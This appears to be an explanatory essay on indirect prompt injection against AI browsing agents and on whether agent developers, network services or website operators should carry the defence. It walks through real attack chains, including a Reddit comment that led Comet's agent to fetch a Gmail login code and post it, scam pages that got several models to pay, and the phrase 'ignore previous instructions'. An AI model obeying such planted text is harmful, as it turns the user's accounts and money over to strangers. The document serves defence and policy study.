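# Who should defend AI agents against attacks planted on the web: agent developers, network services or website operators

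## How text on a web page can take over an AI agent

An AI agent uses a language model and tools, such as a browser or an email account, to carry out tasks for a user. Many of those tasks involve reading web pages written by strangers. Indirect prompt injection (injection, for short) is text that someone places in content an agent will read so that the agent treats it as an instruction. When an injection works, the agent uses its access to the user's accounts and files on behalf of whoever wrote the text.

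Before an agent acts on a web page, someone writes the text, a site publishes it, and other companies carry, index or rate it. Another company has built the agent that reads it. Each of them could do something about a planted instruction, but how much depends on how the attack works.

### What an agent does with a page

The language model inside an agent only produces text. The software around it, the harness, feeds the model content, runs its tools and enforces limits. When a user asks for a summary of a web page, the harness fetches the page, converts it into a form the model can process, and joins it to the user's request and the developer's standing instructions. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* describes this step as plain concatenation, with the model receiving the request and the page as a single input. The model then produces either an answer or a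 request to use a tool, for instance to open another address. If it requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the result to the input and calls the model again, repeating this until the task ends. The model therefore derives its next action from an input that includes the page's text.

The conversion step affects how often an injection works. A harness can pass on the page's full markup, a structured snapshot of the page as a browser renders it, or just the words. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) took 100 injections from real websites and had 13 models summarise the pages in several formats. The models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs on plain text, against 1.1% on markup and 1.1% on snapshots. Plain text discards the signs that a passage was invisible to human readers. Long markup also exceeded some models' input limits, so a fifth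 of the markup runs ended in errors and the 1.1% figure overstates how well that format protects. Snapshots did equally well with far fewer errors (3.5%), which suggests that the structure itself helps. The test covered only summaries, not tool use.

The agent developer builds the agent and so chooses its model, its tools and the form in which it reads pages. The model developer trained the model and may be the same company. The deployer is an organisation that uses an agent built by others to serve its staff or customers.

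### Instructions and data in one stream

Ordinary software has a similar problem called SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and a carelessly built site runs them. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's entry to the database separately, so the database can never execute the entry. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent. In his example, a candidate hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring system to approve it, and the model may do so. A model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the tokens so far, and nothing in that computation inherently sorts them into instructions and data. He thinks it quite possible that developers will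 never be able to prevent prompt injection as fully as they can prevent SQL injection.

Developers now try to supply the missing boundary by labelling each segment of a model's input with a role, such as "user" or "tool output". The model is supposed to obey user text and use tool output only as information. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether these labels determine how a model represents text. They wrapped identical passages of neutral web text in each of five role labels and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to estimate the probability of each role from the model's internal state at a token. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the label. When they then labelled text written like a user's request as tool output, the probe for one model put the probability of "user" at 88% and of "tool"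 at 9%.

The style of the text, which an attacker controls, had outweighed the developer's label. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe registered the least confusion to 70% where it registered the most. Zverev and colleagues had earlier found the same weakness by looking at outputs. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024), they tested nine models of that period and found that none had a dedicated mechanism for separating instructions from data.

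*ASIDE* (2025) describes a different design, in which the model applies a rotation to the numerical representation of data, so that the same word has one form as data and another as an instruction. Models built this way were better at separating instructions from data, even without safety training. The design does not guarantee separation, and only someone who controls the model can adopt it. A website operator cannot mark the site's text in a way that forces the model to treat it as data.

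### The confused deputy

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic account of the attack. Earlier discussion of prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model, which is now called direct injection. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that once a model retrieves outside content, someone who has never used the system can give it instructions. They showed this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in the Edge browser. Hidden text on the page changed what the chatbot did. They noted that the same method would work through emails, code repositories and images.

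Security engineers already called a program in this position a confused deputy. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a company that rented out time on shared computers. Its compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, had permission to write in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user had no right to overwrite it, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the billing information was lost.

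A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate powers on the wrong party's behalf. Hardy does not blame the code that wrote the output, because it was correct until someone gave the compiler the extra permission. His remedy was to tie each permission to the request it serves, so that the compiler would write debugging output with the user's authority and statistics with its own.

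An agent has the same problem as the compiler, but worse. It holds the user's permissions and takes in text from both the user and the page. Hardy's remedy requires a program to keep its two sources of authority separate, which a language model does not do reliably. David C therefore calls such models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to limit what a confused agent could do.

### A comment on a Reddit page

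In August 2025 the browser company Brave published a demonstration of an attack on Comet, a browser with a built-in agent made by the AI search company Perplexity. Chaikin and Kaul Sahib describe the attack in *Agentic Browser Security*.

1. An attacker posts a comment on Reddit and puts instructions for AI systems behind a spoiler tag, the forum's ordinary device for covering text until a reader clicks on it.
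2. A user opens that Reddit page in Comet and clicks the button for a summary.
3. Comet sends part of the page to its model without distinguishing it from the user's request.
4. The agent follows the comment. It opens the user's Perplexity account page, reads the email address there and starts a login, which makes Perplexity email a one-time code.
5. It opens Gmail, where the user is already logged in, and reads the code.
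6. It posts the address and the code as a reply to the original comment. The attacker reads the reply and can take over the account.

The user did nothing after the click in step 2. Browsers enforce a same-origin policy, which stops code on one site from reading data that belongs to another. The policy did not stop this attack because no code on Reddit read data from Gmail. The agent used the user's logins to visit each site in turn, as the user could have done.

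Most of this would have looked normal to the websites involved. Gmail delivered mail to a browser with a valid login, and Perplexity's account service sent a code to the account's owner. Reddit stored the comment containing the instructions and might have flagged it, but could not tell whether an agent would read it or whose permissions that agent would have. Only Comet could compare the user's request for a summary with the agent's visit to the mailbox.

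Brave reported the flaw on 25 July 2025, and Perplexity acknowledged it and issued a first fix two days later. A retest on 28 July found the fix incomplete. By 13 August the flaw appeared to be fixed. Brave published details of the flaw a week later, but afterwards added that further tests had shown Perplexity "still hasn't fully mitigated" this kind of attack. PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection* quotes Perplexity's head of communications as saying that the company had fixed the vulnerability together with Brave. Perplexity later introduced BrowseSafe, a detection system covered in The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes*.

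Brave was developing a rival agent, so it had a commercial interest in the finding. But Trail of Bits, a security firm that Perplexity hired to examine Comet before launch, had found much the same thing. Its *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) reports that injections could extract a user's Gmail data. In one exploit, a web page carried a fake message from the user that sent the agent to a second page and authorised it to share data there. Ye and colleagues later measured this imitation of a user's voice inside models. Kaul Sahib writes in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that Brave's later disclosures showed a problem across the industry.

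### From the author to the user

The Reddit comment took a short route. Other pages make more stops, and the parties at each stop know different things.

Whoever writes the text on a web page knows what it is for. The website operator, which runs the site and the server that delivers its pages, writes some of that text itself (first-party content). Others write the rest (third-party content), such as comments, reviews, listings and advertisements. An operator can police what others post, but giving operators a duty to defend agents doesn't help when the operator is the attacker. An operator can search and edit everything it stores. Looking at the finished page would not be enough, since about 87% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found were invisible to human visitors.

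Network and security services sit between the site and the agent. Content delivery networks store and deliver copies of pages, firewalls filter traffic, and blocklist providers rate addresses. In text/plain's *AI Injection Attacks*, an engineer who works on SmartScreen, Microsoft's service for blocking dangerous sites, calls blocking "wildly insufficient" against injection. Such a service looks for phishing, malware and scams, and would probably not recognise a site that attacks agents. A list of approved sites is little better, because reputable sites carry text written by strangers. Filters can inspect the text itself, but according to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective injections now resemble social engineering, the use of plausible requests to deceive people. A filter therefore has to detect something like a lie, often without the context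 it would need.

Some agents read a copy of the page stored by a crawler, a program that fetches pages in bulk to build a search index or an archive. This copy can differ from the live page. It may still contain an injection that the site has since removed. When Khodayari and colleagues revisited pages from an October 2025 crawl the following January, about a third of the injections placed in ordinary page elements were gone. The copy may also lack an injection that is on the live page, because a site can use cloaking, which means serving different versions to different visitors. The crawler then collects a harmless page, while an agent that visits the site gets the hostile one.

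The harness, the model, the tools and the user are at the far end. The user's intention is known only there, and imperfectly. OpenAI describes an injected email written as a routine follow-up on staffing documents. It succeeded in half of the tests when the user had asked for thorough research on the day's emails about a new employee process. That request was broad enough that handling employee records could seem like part of the task. A request to summarise a Reddit page makes it much clearer which actions the user wants.

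| Party | What it can see | What it can change | What it cannot know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the text | The text and its purpose | The wording and where to post it | Which agents will read it, and with what permissions |
| Website operator | All text on its server, hidden or not | Remove, edit or label text; refuse visitors | The visitor's task; what the agent will do next |
| Network and security services | Addresses and traffic patterns; page text where they handle it | Block a site; filter a page in transit | What the user asked for; often, who wrote a passage |
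| Crawler or search index | The version of the page it received | Drop or flag a page; refresh its copy | Whether an agent gets the same version; the user's task |
| Agent developer, through the harness | The user's request, the page as fetched, every tool call | The page's format, the available tools, limits and approval steps | Who really wrote the text; what a vague request was meant to cover |
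| Model developer | Training data and test results; live inputs only if it also runs the model | How the model treats instructions in outside text | Which tools and accounts others will connect to the model |
| Deployer | Its own staff's or customers' uses, and logs if the agent provides them | Which accounts and data the agent may reach | What a page will contain; how the model will respond |
| Providers of tools and accounts, such as email | A request with a valid login | Limits on actions; extra confirmation | Whether the user or a web page prompted the request |
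| User | The visible page, the agent's answer, any request for approval | The task, the logins, the approval | The hidden text the model received |

The entries describe typical positions, and one company can hold several of them. In the Comet case, for example, Perplexity built the agent and also ran the account service that the attacker was after. Nearly every party in the table could make a useful change, so each can easily say that another should act. The question is which party should carry the primary burden, meaning the duty to prevent the harm even if no other party does anything.

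## Who plants instructions for AI agents on the web

Requiring website operators to keep injections off their pages can work only if they are willing to do it. Khodayari and colleagues searched public pages and found that operators had written about four in five of the injections themselves. Many of these operators want to stop AI companies from copying their text or to catch bots that fill in forms, and few appear to be thieves. However, security companies have also found pages built to make agents spend money.

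### A search of 1.2 billion addresses

Khodayari and colleagues worked mainly from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They processed about half of its October 2025 edition, or 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). Running a machine-learning detector on that many pages would have cost too much, so they searched for phrases. They collected wording such as "ignore previous instructions" from earlier research and published attacks, then swapped in synonyms to produce a list of 3,963 phrases.

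The search produced 27,860 matches. Many were false positives, because tutorials and news articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases. Two reviewers grouped the matches by wording and position and checked them by hand, keeping only text that worked as an instruction to a machine. That left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts, or about one in 124,000 pages and one in 87,000 hosts.

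The reviewers also recorded who had supplied each injection.

| Who supplied the text | Injections | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The website operator (first-party content) | 9,731 (80.6%) | 7,491 | 179 |
| Owners of job postings, marketplace listings and similar content | 2,124 (17.6%) | 2,058 | 25 |
| Users, in comments and posts | 220 (1.8%) | 127 | 81 |

User comments and posts supplied 1.8% of the injections but account for 28% of the hosts. The shares differ because an operator can put the same line on thousands of pages with one setting, which gives such sites a lot of weight in a count of injections. Counting injections therefore understates how many operators an attack like the one on Reddit concerns.

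More than half of the first-party injections were in HTTP headers, fields that a server sends with a page but browsers do not display. Normally only someone who controls the server can set them. Operators have begun to settle on names for these fields, mostly X-AI and X-LLM, but such a field is not always an injection. ilSoftware.it's *Un sito può dare ordini nascosti agli agenti AI* describes a newer search by Signals Corps, which examined 217 million server responses from a 2026 Common Crawl archive. Nearly 8,000 sites sent headers addressed to AI systems, and some of these were clear attempts at manipulation. A research project that studies which agents obey used a header on its site to urge them to run a command that downloads a security scanner.

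To see a wider range of injections, Khodayari and colleagues added 3,312 from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet. These additions cannot show how common injections are, because the researchers retrieved only pages that matched a phrase. The combined set has 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts and is the source of the figures below on purpose and visibility.

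Much of the text in this set is copied, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of the injections. One template, an order to return a fixed string indefinitely, appears on 1,018 hosts, and the X-LLM header appears on 1,017. The near match suggests that these instructions come from one shared piece of software or one copied configuration, rather than from a thousand operators separately trying to confuse AI systems.

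### What the authors want

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the injections by purpose, and one injection could have several. The largest group, with 8,894, was meant to disrupt the AI reading the page. Nearly all of these were instructions to produce useless output, such as random numbers or the word "cabbage" five million times. There were 4,093 meant to restrict the use of personal information or copyrighted work, and 3,096 meant to detect bots. About 1,500 were meant to promote a product, a source, a favourable review or, in 48 cases, a job candidate. Only 13 were meant to extract data. Nine of those targeted the system's standing instructions and four targeted secrets such as access keys.

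Bot detection usually works by challenge and response. For example, an employer adds a line to a job advertisement telling AI assistants to begin the application with "I AM A BOT". Human applicants ignore the line, so the employer can discard any application that contains the phrase. A smaller number of bot-detection instructions are honeypots, which trick an agent into revealing itself. One honeypot requires the agent to request a particular page and include its model's name and the sum of two numbers in the request. An ordinary crawler would not do the addition, so a correct answer shows that a language model read and followed the instruction.

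Defensive injections are instructions that a site or an author plants to repel, detect or restrict automated readers. Khodayari and colleagues class demands for useless output as offensive, but the two categories overlap. One of their data-protection examples contains an order to return random numbers, followed by a claim that anyone who trains on the site gives up their own intellectual property. Crawlers and scrapers, which copy content in bulk, are the main targets of defensive injections and of much of the disruption, so site owners fighting scrapers with cruder methods probably planted some of the "offensive" injections. Google also found authors who only wanted AI summaries of their pages to include extra context.

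Most of these authors hide their instructions. Around 70% of the injections were in places that browsers never display, such as headers, code comments and metadata. Styling hid another 2,703, for example by matching the text color to the background or covering the text with another element. The researchers could confirm only 236 as visible, and most of the rest had disappeared by the time they checked. Since so few were visible, thousands of the defensive injections must also have been hidden. A filter that treats hidden instructions as hostile would therefore flag many that are only meant to keep scrapers away.

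### How often models obey

In the summarising test described in the previous section, models followed planted instructions most often on plain text, at a rate of 3.9%. The rate was 0.2% on a fourth format, the raw server response with its headers. A quarter of the runs on raw responses failed because the input was too long for the model, which partly explains the low rate. Khodayari and colleagues read all 5,200 results by hand.

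The models followed the injection in 81 runs in total, 50 of which came from the three smallest models. On plain text, those three followed it 8% of the time, compared with roughly 2% to 3% for the other groups. The two closed-source models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini, pointed out the injection in a quarter of their runs. But in six runs across the study, a model identified the injection and followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

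The models only wrote summaries, so these rates are weak evidence of what happens when an agent can act. A model that prints random numbers spoils a summary but doesn't expose anyone's password. An agent with a mailbox and a long task might be easier or harder to divert, depending on its tools and limits. The format also matters, because if any of the 100 injections were in headers, the models never received them in the other three formats and could not have obeyed them.

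The phrase search is also more likely to find crude injections. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections contain an order for the model to abandon its task, but many of their search phrases were such orders. The search could miss polite, plausible requests, which OpenAI considers most effective, as well as text in other languages or inside images. Khodayari and colleagues therefore treat their total as a lower bound.

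Common Crawl largely misses pages behind a login, much of social media and any injection that a site hides from crawlers by cloaking. Strangers write most of the text in a social feed or a mailbox, so the operator's share of the injections there is probably much smaller than the 80.6% first-party share. Agents that handle personal business spend much of their time in such places.

### Attacks for money

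Security companies search for malicious pages rather than sampling the web, and their results contain more crime. Unit 42 is a research group at Palo Alto Networks, which sells web filtering and AI security products. Its *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, describes twelve cases from the company's monitoring data, along with what it believes to be the first real attempt to get past an AI system that reviews advertisements. The page sold "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. It contained 24 injections, some of which claimed that a compliance team had already approved the advertisement. The page's creator had labelled them in the code according to how they were hidden. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working on an ad checker in actual use.

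The twelve cases include pages that try to make an agent buy running shoes, subscribe to a paid plan, donate through the payment company Stripe or send $5,000 by PayPal. These are the harms that a duty to protect agents is supposed to prevent. It is harder to say how common they are. Unit 42 reports that the most frequent aims in its data were irrelevant output (28.6%), destruction of data (14.2%) and getting past content moderation (9.5%), but it does not say how many pages it scanned or how many injections it found.

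Its severity ratings also need careful reading, because they reflect what the author asked for, whether or not any agent could do it. A hidden comment with instructions for an AI system to delete its database therefore counts as critical. Unit 42 rates the "cabbage" line, which it found in a blog post about accessibility settings, as low severity. Yet the report includes the post's address in its "indicators of compromise", the kind of list security teams use to find and block threats. The same list contains the fake advertisement.

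Zscaler, which also sells detection, goes further in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* by testing whether such pages work. Mascellino's news report of the same title appeared on 6 July 2026. In the first of two campaigns, the attacker built a site that posed as the documentation of a Python library and filled it with keywords to rank high in searches. Metadata and off-screen text presented a $3 licence key as the way to fix an error. The page offered a card payment link and code that would send a small sum in cryptocurrency to a fixed wallet and then display a fake key. Human developers who visited the site saw the same offer.

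Zscaler built an agent with browsing and payment tools, told it to operate independently and set no spending limit. It then sent the agent to the page in a sandbox with no real money, repeating the test with 26 models. Four models paid, two versions of Meta's Llama and two of Google's Gemini. The wallet had received real payments, but they were larger than the amounts the page requested, so they are not evidence that the page had deceived anyone's agent.

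The second campaign used a fake site imitating DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text instructed models to rank the fake site first and treat it as official. No model accepted the fake when the agent also had the genuine site. GPT-5.4 accepted it when the agent had other sources but not the genuine site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so when the agent had only the fake site. An agent developer could act on this result by giving the agent a trusted reference.

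Four of 26 models is about 15%, above the 3.9% that Khodayari and colleagues measured on plain text, but the two tests measured different things. The library page made the payment look like a step in the user's task, and the agent had the means to pay. Most injections in the larger study call for actions unrelated to the task, which makes them easier to recognise. Zscaler calls its findings "measurable real-world impact", though it reports no user whose agent paid.

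The two companies' samples also overlap. The running-shoe site on Unit 42's list is one of ten that Zscaler links to a single GitHub account, so one author may be behind a good part of the known payment scams. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint also found a page that spelled out a complete PayPal transaction for agents, and that Google counted 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. Neither company found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, although Forcepoint thought that templates shared across sites suggested organised tooling. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes several of Forcepoint's examples as fairly innocuous. Attackers have tried to rob users through their agents, but few such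 attempts have been documented.

### Attacker, host or defender

A website operator can attack agents with an injection, unknowingly host someone else's, or write one as a defense. How much agents can rely on the operator depends on the case.

Fraud was already illegal when someone built the fake library documentation, so a further duty on website operators would hardly have stopped them. A new rule might help someone else get the site taken down, but an operator with ten sites would still have nine. Protection against this kind of operator has to come from agent developers or from the network services between the agent and the site.

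A website operator who hosts planted instructions unwittingly is a better candidate for defending agents. Reddit gained nothing from the comment in the Comet demonstration and had no reason to keep it. But such text would be much harder to find on some sites than on others. Injections in job postings and other listings averaged about 85 per host, so cleaning up a few platforms would remove most of them. Those in comments and posts averaged fewer than three per host, and an operator would have to inspect every contribution to find them. Many operators would struggle to do that. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates of injection among the 10,000 most popular sites and a concentration among sites ranked between 100,000th and millionth, where dedicated security staff are probably rare.

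The host also has to decide which injections to remove. An employer who adds the "I AM A BOT" line to an advertisement on a job board has planted a defensive injection on someone else's site. If the board deletes the line, the employer loses a way of spotting automated applications, but if the line stays, an agent may spoil a user's application without the user knowing.

Website operators who write defensive injections have the least reason to help protect agents. Their injections work only while agents obey text on web pages, and a duty to protect agents would require them to guard against that weakness. They would lose this defense anyway if agent developers made agents ignore such text. Friendly injections depend on the same weakness. Unit 42's article opens with a directive telling AI agents to treat the page as educational and not to follow the commands it quotes. An agent that ignored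 all instructions in web pages would ignore that warning too, but it would not need the warning.

A single page can also combine these roles. Unit 42 found a personal website whose hidden text turned some AI readers away while telling recruitment systems that the owner was "extremely qualified". The first instruction is defensive, and the second is an attempt to rig a hiring decision. A rule against only the second would depend on the author's purpose, which is often unclear from the wording. Khodayari and colleagues closely read the injections they had collected but could not reliably identify a specific purpose for 2,632 of them.

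## How to decide who should carry a defence

People may agree on every fact about a hijacked agent and still disagree about who is "responsible" for it, because the word has at least four meanings. It can refer to whoever caused the harm, could have prevented it, had a duty to prevent it or has to pay for it.

The law professors Lichtman and Posner (2004), in *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable*, use the example of a retailer's delivery van. A driver who carelessly hits a pedestrian causes the harm, but the retailer might have prevented it by inspecting the van each morning or testing its drivers for drugs. Whether it had a duty to do so is a separate question. Under the usual rule for employers, the retailer must pay even if it took every reasonable precaution.

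In the Comet demonstration, the person who posted the Reddit comment caused the harm. Reddit could have deleted the comment, Perplexity could have limited what its agent could do while summarising the page, and the user could have logged out of Gmail. These facts don't settle who had a duty to act, and the party with that duty doesn't have to be the one that pays for the harm. New Zealand has replaced lawsuits with a compensation scheme for many ordinary accidents. The legal philosopher Coleman (2005) uses this example in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents* to show how replaceable accident law is. A country could likewise require one party to defend agents and have an insurer or a public fund compensate users who are harmed.

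Engineers and lawyers have developed several ways to decide who should have the duty to prevent a harm, based on who knows enough to prevent it, who can prevent it most cheaply, or whose help the wrongdoer needs.

### The end-to-end argument

In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) considered where in a computer network to put functions such as error checking. They argued that some functions need knowledge that only the programs at the two ends of a connection have. The network between them therefore cannot perform these functions completely and correctly, although a partial version in the network may improve performance.

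The main example in "End-to-End Arguments in System Design" is copying a file from computer A to computer B. The disk at A may return bad data, the software may copy the data incorrectly, a processor may briefly malfunction, the network may lose or alter part of the file, and either computer may crash. An engineer could try to make every step reliable, but that would require a lot of correct software, much of it written by other people.

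The alternative is to store the original with a checksum, a short number computed from the file's contents. After the transfer, B reads its copy back from disk, recomputes the checksum and sends it to A. If the two numbers differ, the program repeats the transfer. This catches errors from all of those sources. Even a perfectly reliable network would remove only one source, so the program would still need the checksum.

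A partial check can also do damage if people mistake it for a complete one. A network at MIT checked data each time it travelled between gateways, the computers that joined local networks together, so programmers assumed that transmission was reliable. But the data was unprotected inside each gateway, and a faulty one swapped two bytes about once in every million. The swaps corrupted parts of an operating system's source code, and the owners had to check their files by hand against old printouts. Agent developers could make the same mistake if they relied on websites or network filters to remove injections.

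Partial measures in the network can still be worthwhile. If a network loses one message in a hundred, a file sent as 100 messages arrives complete only about 37% of the time, and longer files succeed far less often. Making the network more reliable avoids many repeated transfers. But a feature added to a shared network burdens everyone who uses it, including those who don't need the feature. A rule that every website must scan for injections would similarly burden sites that agents never visit.

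Saltzer and colleagues call their argument a guideline rather than an absolute rule, because the answer it gives depends on what counts as an end. In a phone call, the listener can ask the speaker to repeat a word, so the network should deliver the sound on time even if it is slightly damaged. With a voice message, the receiving end is a recorder and nobody can ask the speaker to repeat anything, so accuracy in the network is more useful.

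The best-known objection to the end-to-end argument is that it assumes the parties at both ends share a goal. Rickard, in *The End-to-End Principle in System Design*, notes that Clark returned to the subject in 2000, when the internet had many users, such as spammers, who might not act in others' interests. In the file transfer, both parties want an accurate copy. When an agent reads a hostile page, the attacker controls the sending end, and the agent has no check as decisive as a checksum. The end-to-end argument therefore gives a good reason to put a defence in the agent, but it doesn't guarantee that the defence will be good enough.

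### The least-cost avoider

Guido Calabresi's book *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) made cost the central consideration. Coleman explains the aim as minimising the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. Spending $10 to prevent an expected loss of $8 makes society poorer. Calabresi also counted the burden of bearing losses, which is lighter when many people share it, and the expense of running the legal system.

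The least-cost avoider is the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest total cost. The Federalist Society's *Best Cost Avoider* attributes to Calabresi the view that this party should sometimes pay for the prevention.

Sometimes the law does not need to identify the party best able to carry a duty. According to Lichtman and Posner, if wrongdoers are easy to identify and can pay for the damage, and everyone involved can bargain easily, contracts will move the duty to that party. The retailer and the driver can agree on morning inspections whatever the legal rule. Planted instructions rarely meet these conditions, because the attackers are often anonymous and an agent's user cannot negotiate with every site the agent might read. So if the law gives the duty to the wrong party, contracts probably won't move it.

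One objection is that courts and regulators can't know enough to identify the least-cost avoider. *The Economics of Strict Liability* summarises Rizzo's argument that such calculations are an illusion because technology changes and social cost has no objective measure. Rizzo prefers strict liability, under which a person whose conduct was the proximate cause of damage pays for it, however reasonable the conduct was.

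For injections, the objection is stronger than the proposed remedy. A regulator would have to know what each defence costs and how much it stops, and a new model or a new attack could change both figures. But under strict liability, the proposed remedy, the parties would argue over whether the developer or the website had also caused the loss, because the attacker is plainly a cause but usually out of reach.

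Coleman objects on moral grounds. Courts used to ask whether one person should compensate another for a particular harm, whereas Calabresi asked what society should do about accidents in general. Coleman thinks this change has done more harm than good, because an accident may involve a wrong or the violation of a right as well as a cost. If a website could remove an injection for $1 and a developer would have to spend $2 to make its agent resist it, cost alone would favour making the website act, but a user might reasonably reply that the developer sold an agent it knew would follow strangers' instructions.

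The attacker is the cheapest avoider, since not writing the text costs nothing. The calculation is therefore useful only for comparing parties that the law can reach. It also identifies a single party only when one precaution makes the others unnecessary, as when a house has one door and only one resident needs to lock it. If two precautions stop different attacks, the cheapest arrangement may include both.

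### Gatekeeper liability

Another approach is to impose liability on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it, which Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, calls gatekeeper liability. Accountants and lawyers are the standard examples, since a company may be unable to carry out a fraud without their services. The threat of liability gives them a reason to refuse. An attacker planting an injection needs somewhere to put the text, so forums and advertising networks might be gatekeepers too.

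Lichtman and Posner consider this kind of indirect liability most attractive when the law cannot reach the wrongdoers and someone else is well placed to detect or deter them. They add that being able to prevent a harm does not by itself justify a duty to prevent it. A telephone company could reduce crank calls by monitoring its customers, but the monitoring would invade their privacy and interfere with many legitimate calls.

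The main weakness of gatekeeping is that wrongdoers can go elsewhere. Kraakman's later survey, *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (1998), states that gatekeeping against intentional misconduct depends largely on how easily wrongdoers can avoid honest gatekeepers. Zittrain's *History of Online Gatekeeping* gives the example of Grokster, a company that distributed file-sharing software. Grokster lost a major copyright case, but the ruling had no practical effect on the spread of such software, and newer versions often had no central service for a court to shut down. Similarly, an attacker whose comments Reddit deletes can open a website, though fewer people will send their agents there.

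Gatekeepers may also refuse too much. Hamdani argues in *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs?* that full liability would lead internet providers to censor excessively, because their incentives differ from those of their users. Lichtman and Posner reply that many businesses create benefits they cannot charge for. They point out that restaurants bring customers to neighbouring shops, yet no city stops enforcing its health code to attract restaurants. If liability drives away too many internet subscribers, they argue, the government should subsidise access.

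That reply works better for internet access than for comments, because a subsidy may keep a subscriber online but won't restore a harmless post that a platform deleted out of caution. A platform loses almost nothing by deleting one post, so if it were liable for attacks, it would probably remove the "I AM A BOT" lines in job advertisements along with them.

Liability can discourage a gatekeeper from looking for problems. Lichtman and Posner describe two American defamation cases from the 1990s. One court treated the online service CompuServe as a passive distributor and did not hold it liable for what it carried. On similar facts, another court treated Prodigy as a publisher because it had used staff and software to delete messages. The rulings gave online services a reason not to filter at all. Kraakman reports that companies strictly liable for their employees face a related problem, because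 monitoring can produce evidence against the company. He sees a natural remedy in a negligence rule, which makes a company liable only if it fails to take reasonable steps.

A lighter form of the duty would require only reporting. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) discusses a proposal by Gadinis and Mangels, based on money-laundering rules, that gatekeepers report suspected wrongdoing to regulators without having to block it. A job board with this duty could report a suspicious template without deciding what its author intended.

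### Internet providers and infected computers

Lichtman and Posner wrote about an earlier problem in which one party could prevent harm to others but had to bear the cost. Malicious software can turn a home computer into a source of spam or attacks without its owner noticing. The owner's internet provider can detect the unusual traffic and disconnect the computer until someone removes the software. But the provider pays for the monitoring and support calls, while most of the benefit goes to people on other networks.

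Forged source addresses create the same mismatch. Each packet of data carries its sender's address, but the sending computer can write a false one. An attacker can send thousands of requests that appear to come from a victim, so the replies go to the victim and overload its connection. The attacker's internet provider knows which addresses it assigned to that customer and can block packets that carry any other. Providers further along the route usually can't tell that the address is false.

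The end-to-end argument gives different results for detecting infected computers and for stopping forged addresses. Software on an infected computer can examine its files, and Lichtman and Posner accept that owners are often better placed than providers to discover that someone has hacked their machines. For forged addresses, filtering by the sender's provider is the better choice, even though the provider is part of the network, because it has the necessary knowledge. The sender is hostile, and the receiver cannot check the address by looking at the packet.

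Lichtman and Posner suggest that providers could compare a customer's traffic with past patterns, phone customers whose computers behave oddly, or refuse to connect customers with outdated virus protection. But they do not estimate what these measures would cost or how many attacks they would stop, and they say that they "are not experts on Internet technologies". Their case rests on the provider's position and its contract with every customer. They also want customers to keep part of the liability, so that they continue to protect themselves.

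As gatekeepers, providers have the expected weakness that criminals can bypass the regulated ones. Lichtman and Posner consider a world where 199 of 200 countries regulate their providers perfectly, but criminals anywhere could still route attacks through the last one. They answer that providers in the other countries could still detect suspicious traffic and slow its spread, and that those countries could agree to refuse traffic from any country with lax rules.

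American providers acted for reasons other than liability. Lichtman and Posner wrote their essay to oppose a trend in Congress and the courts towards immunity. A working paper from the Mercatus Center, which Technology Liberation Front (2012) introduces, criticises them for ignoring the informal institutions that providers had developed against malware and botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. Providers had set their own rules for preventing harm, punishing offenders and making amends, and enforced them on one another without a court.

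Providers were in a good position to do this because they depend on one another to carry traffic. A provider that ignores complaints risks losing the others' cooperation. Even with such rules, providers may have spent too little on protecting people outside their networks, and so prevented less harm than they should have. Website operators have less influence over each other. A small forum hardly depends on other forums, although it may depend heavily on a search engine or a hosting company.

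### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that injections cause an expected loss of $200m a year, with 40% ($80m) coming through malicious sites and 60% ($120m) through honest sites that carry someone else's text.

If nobody acts, society loses $200m, of which $120m passes through honest sites and $80m comes from malicious ones. Agent developers can spend $40m to stop 80% of the whole loss, which leaves $40m and brings the total cost to $80m. Alternatively, a million honest sites can spend $100 each, or $100m altogether, to stop 90% of the loss that passes through them. That leaves $12m, plus the $80m from malicious sites, which they can't prevent. The total cost is then $192m, only $8m less than if nobody acted. Developers are therefore the least-cost avoider if only one group acts.

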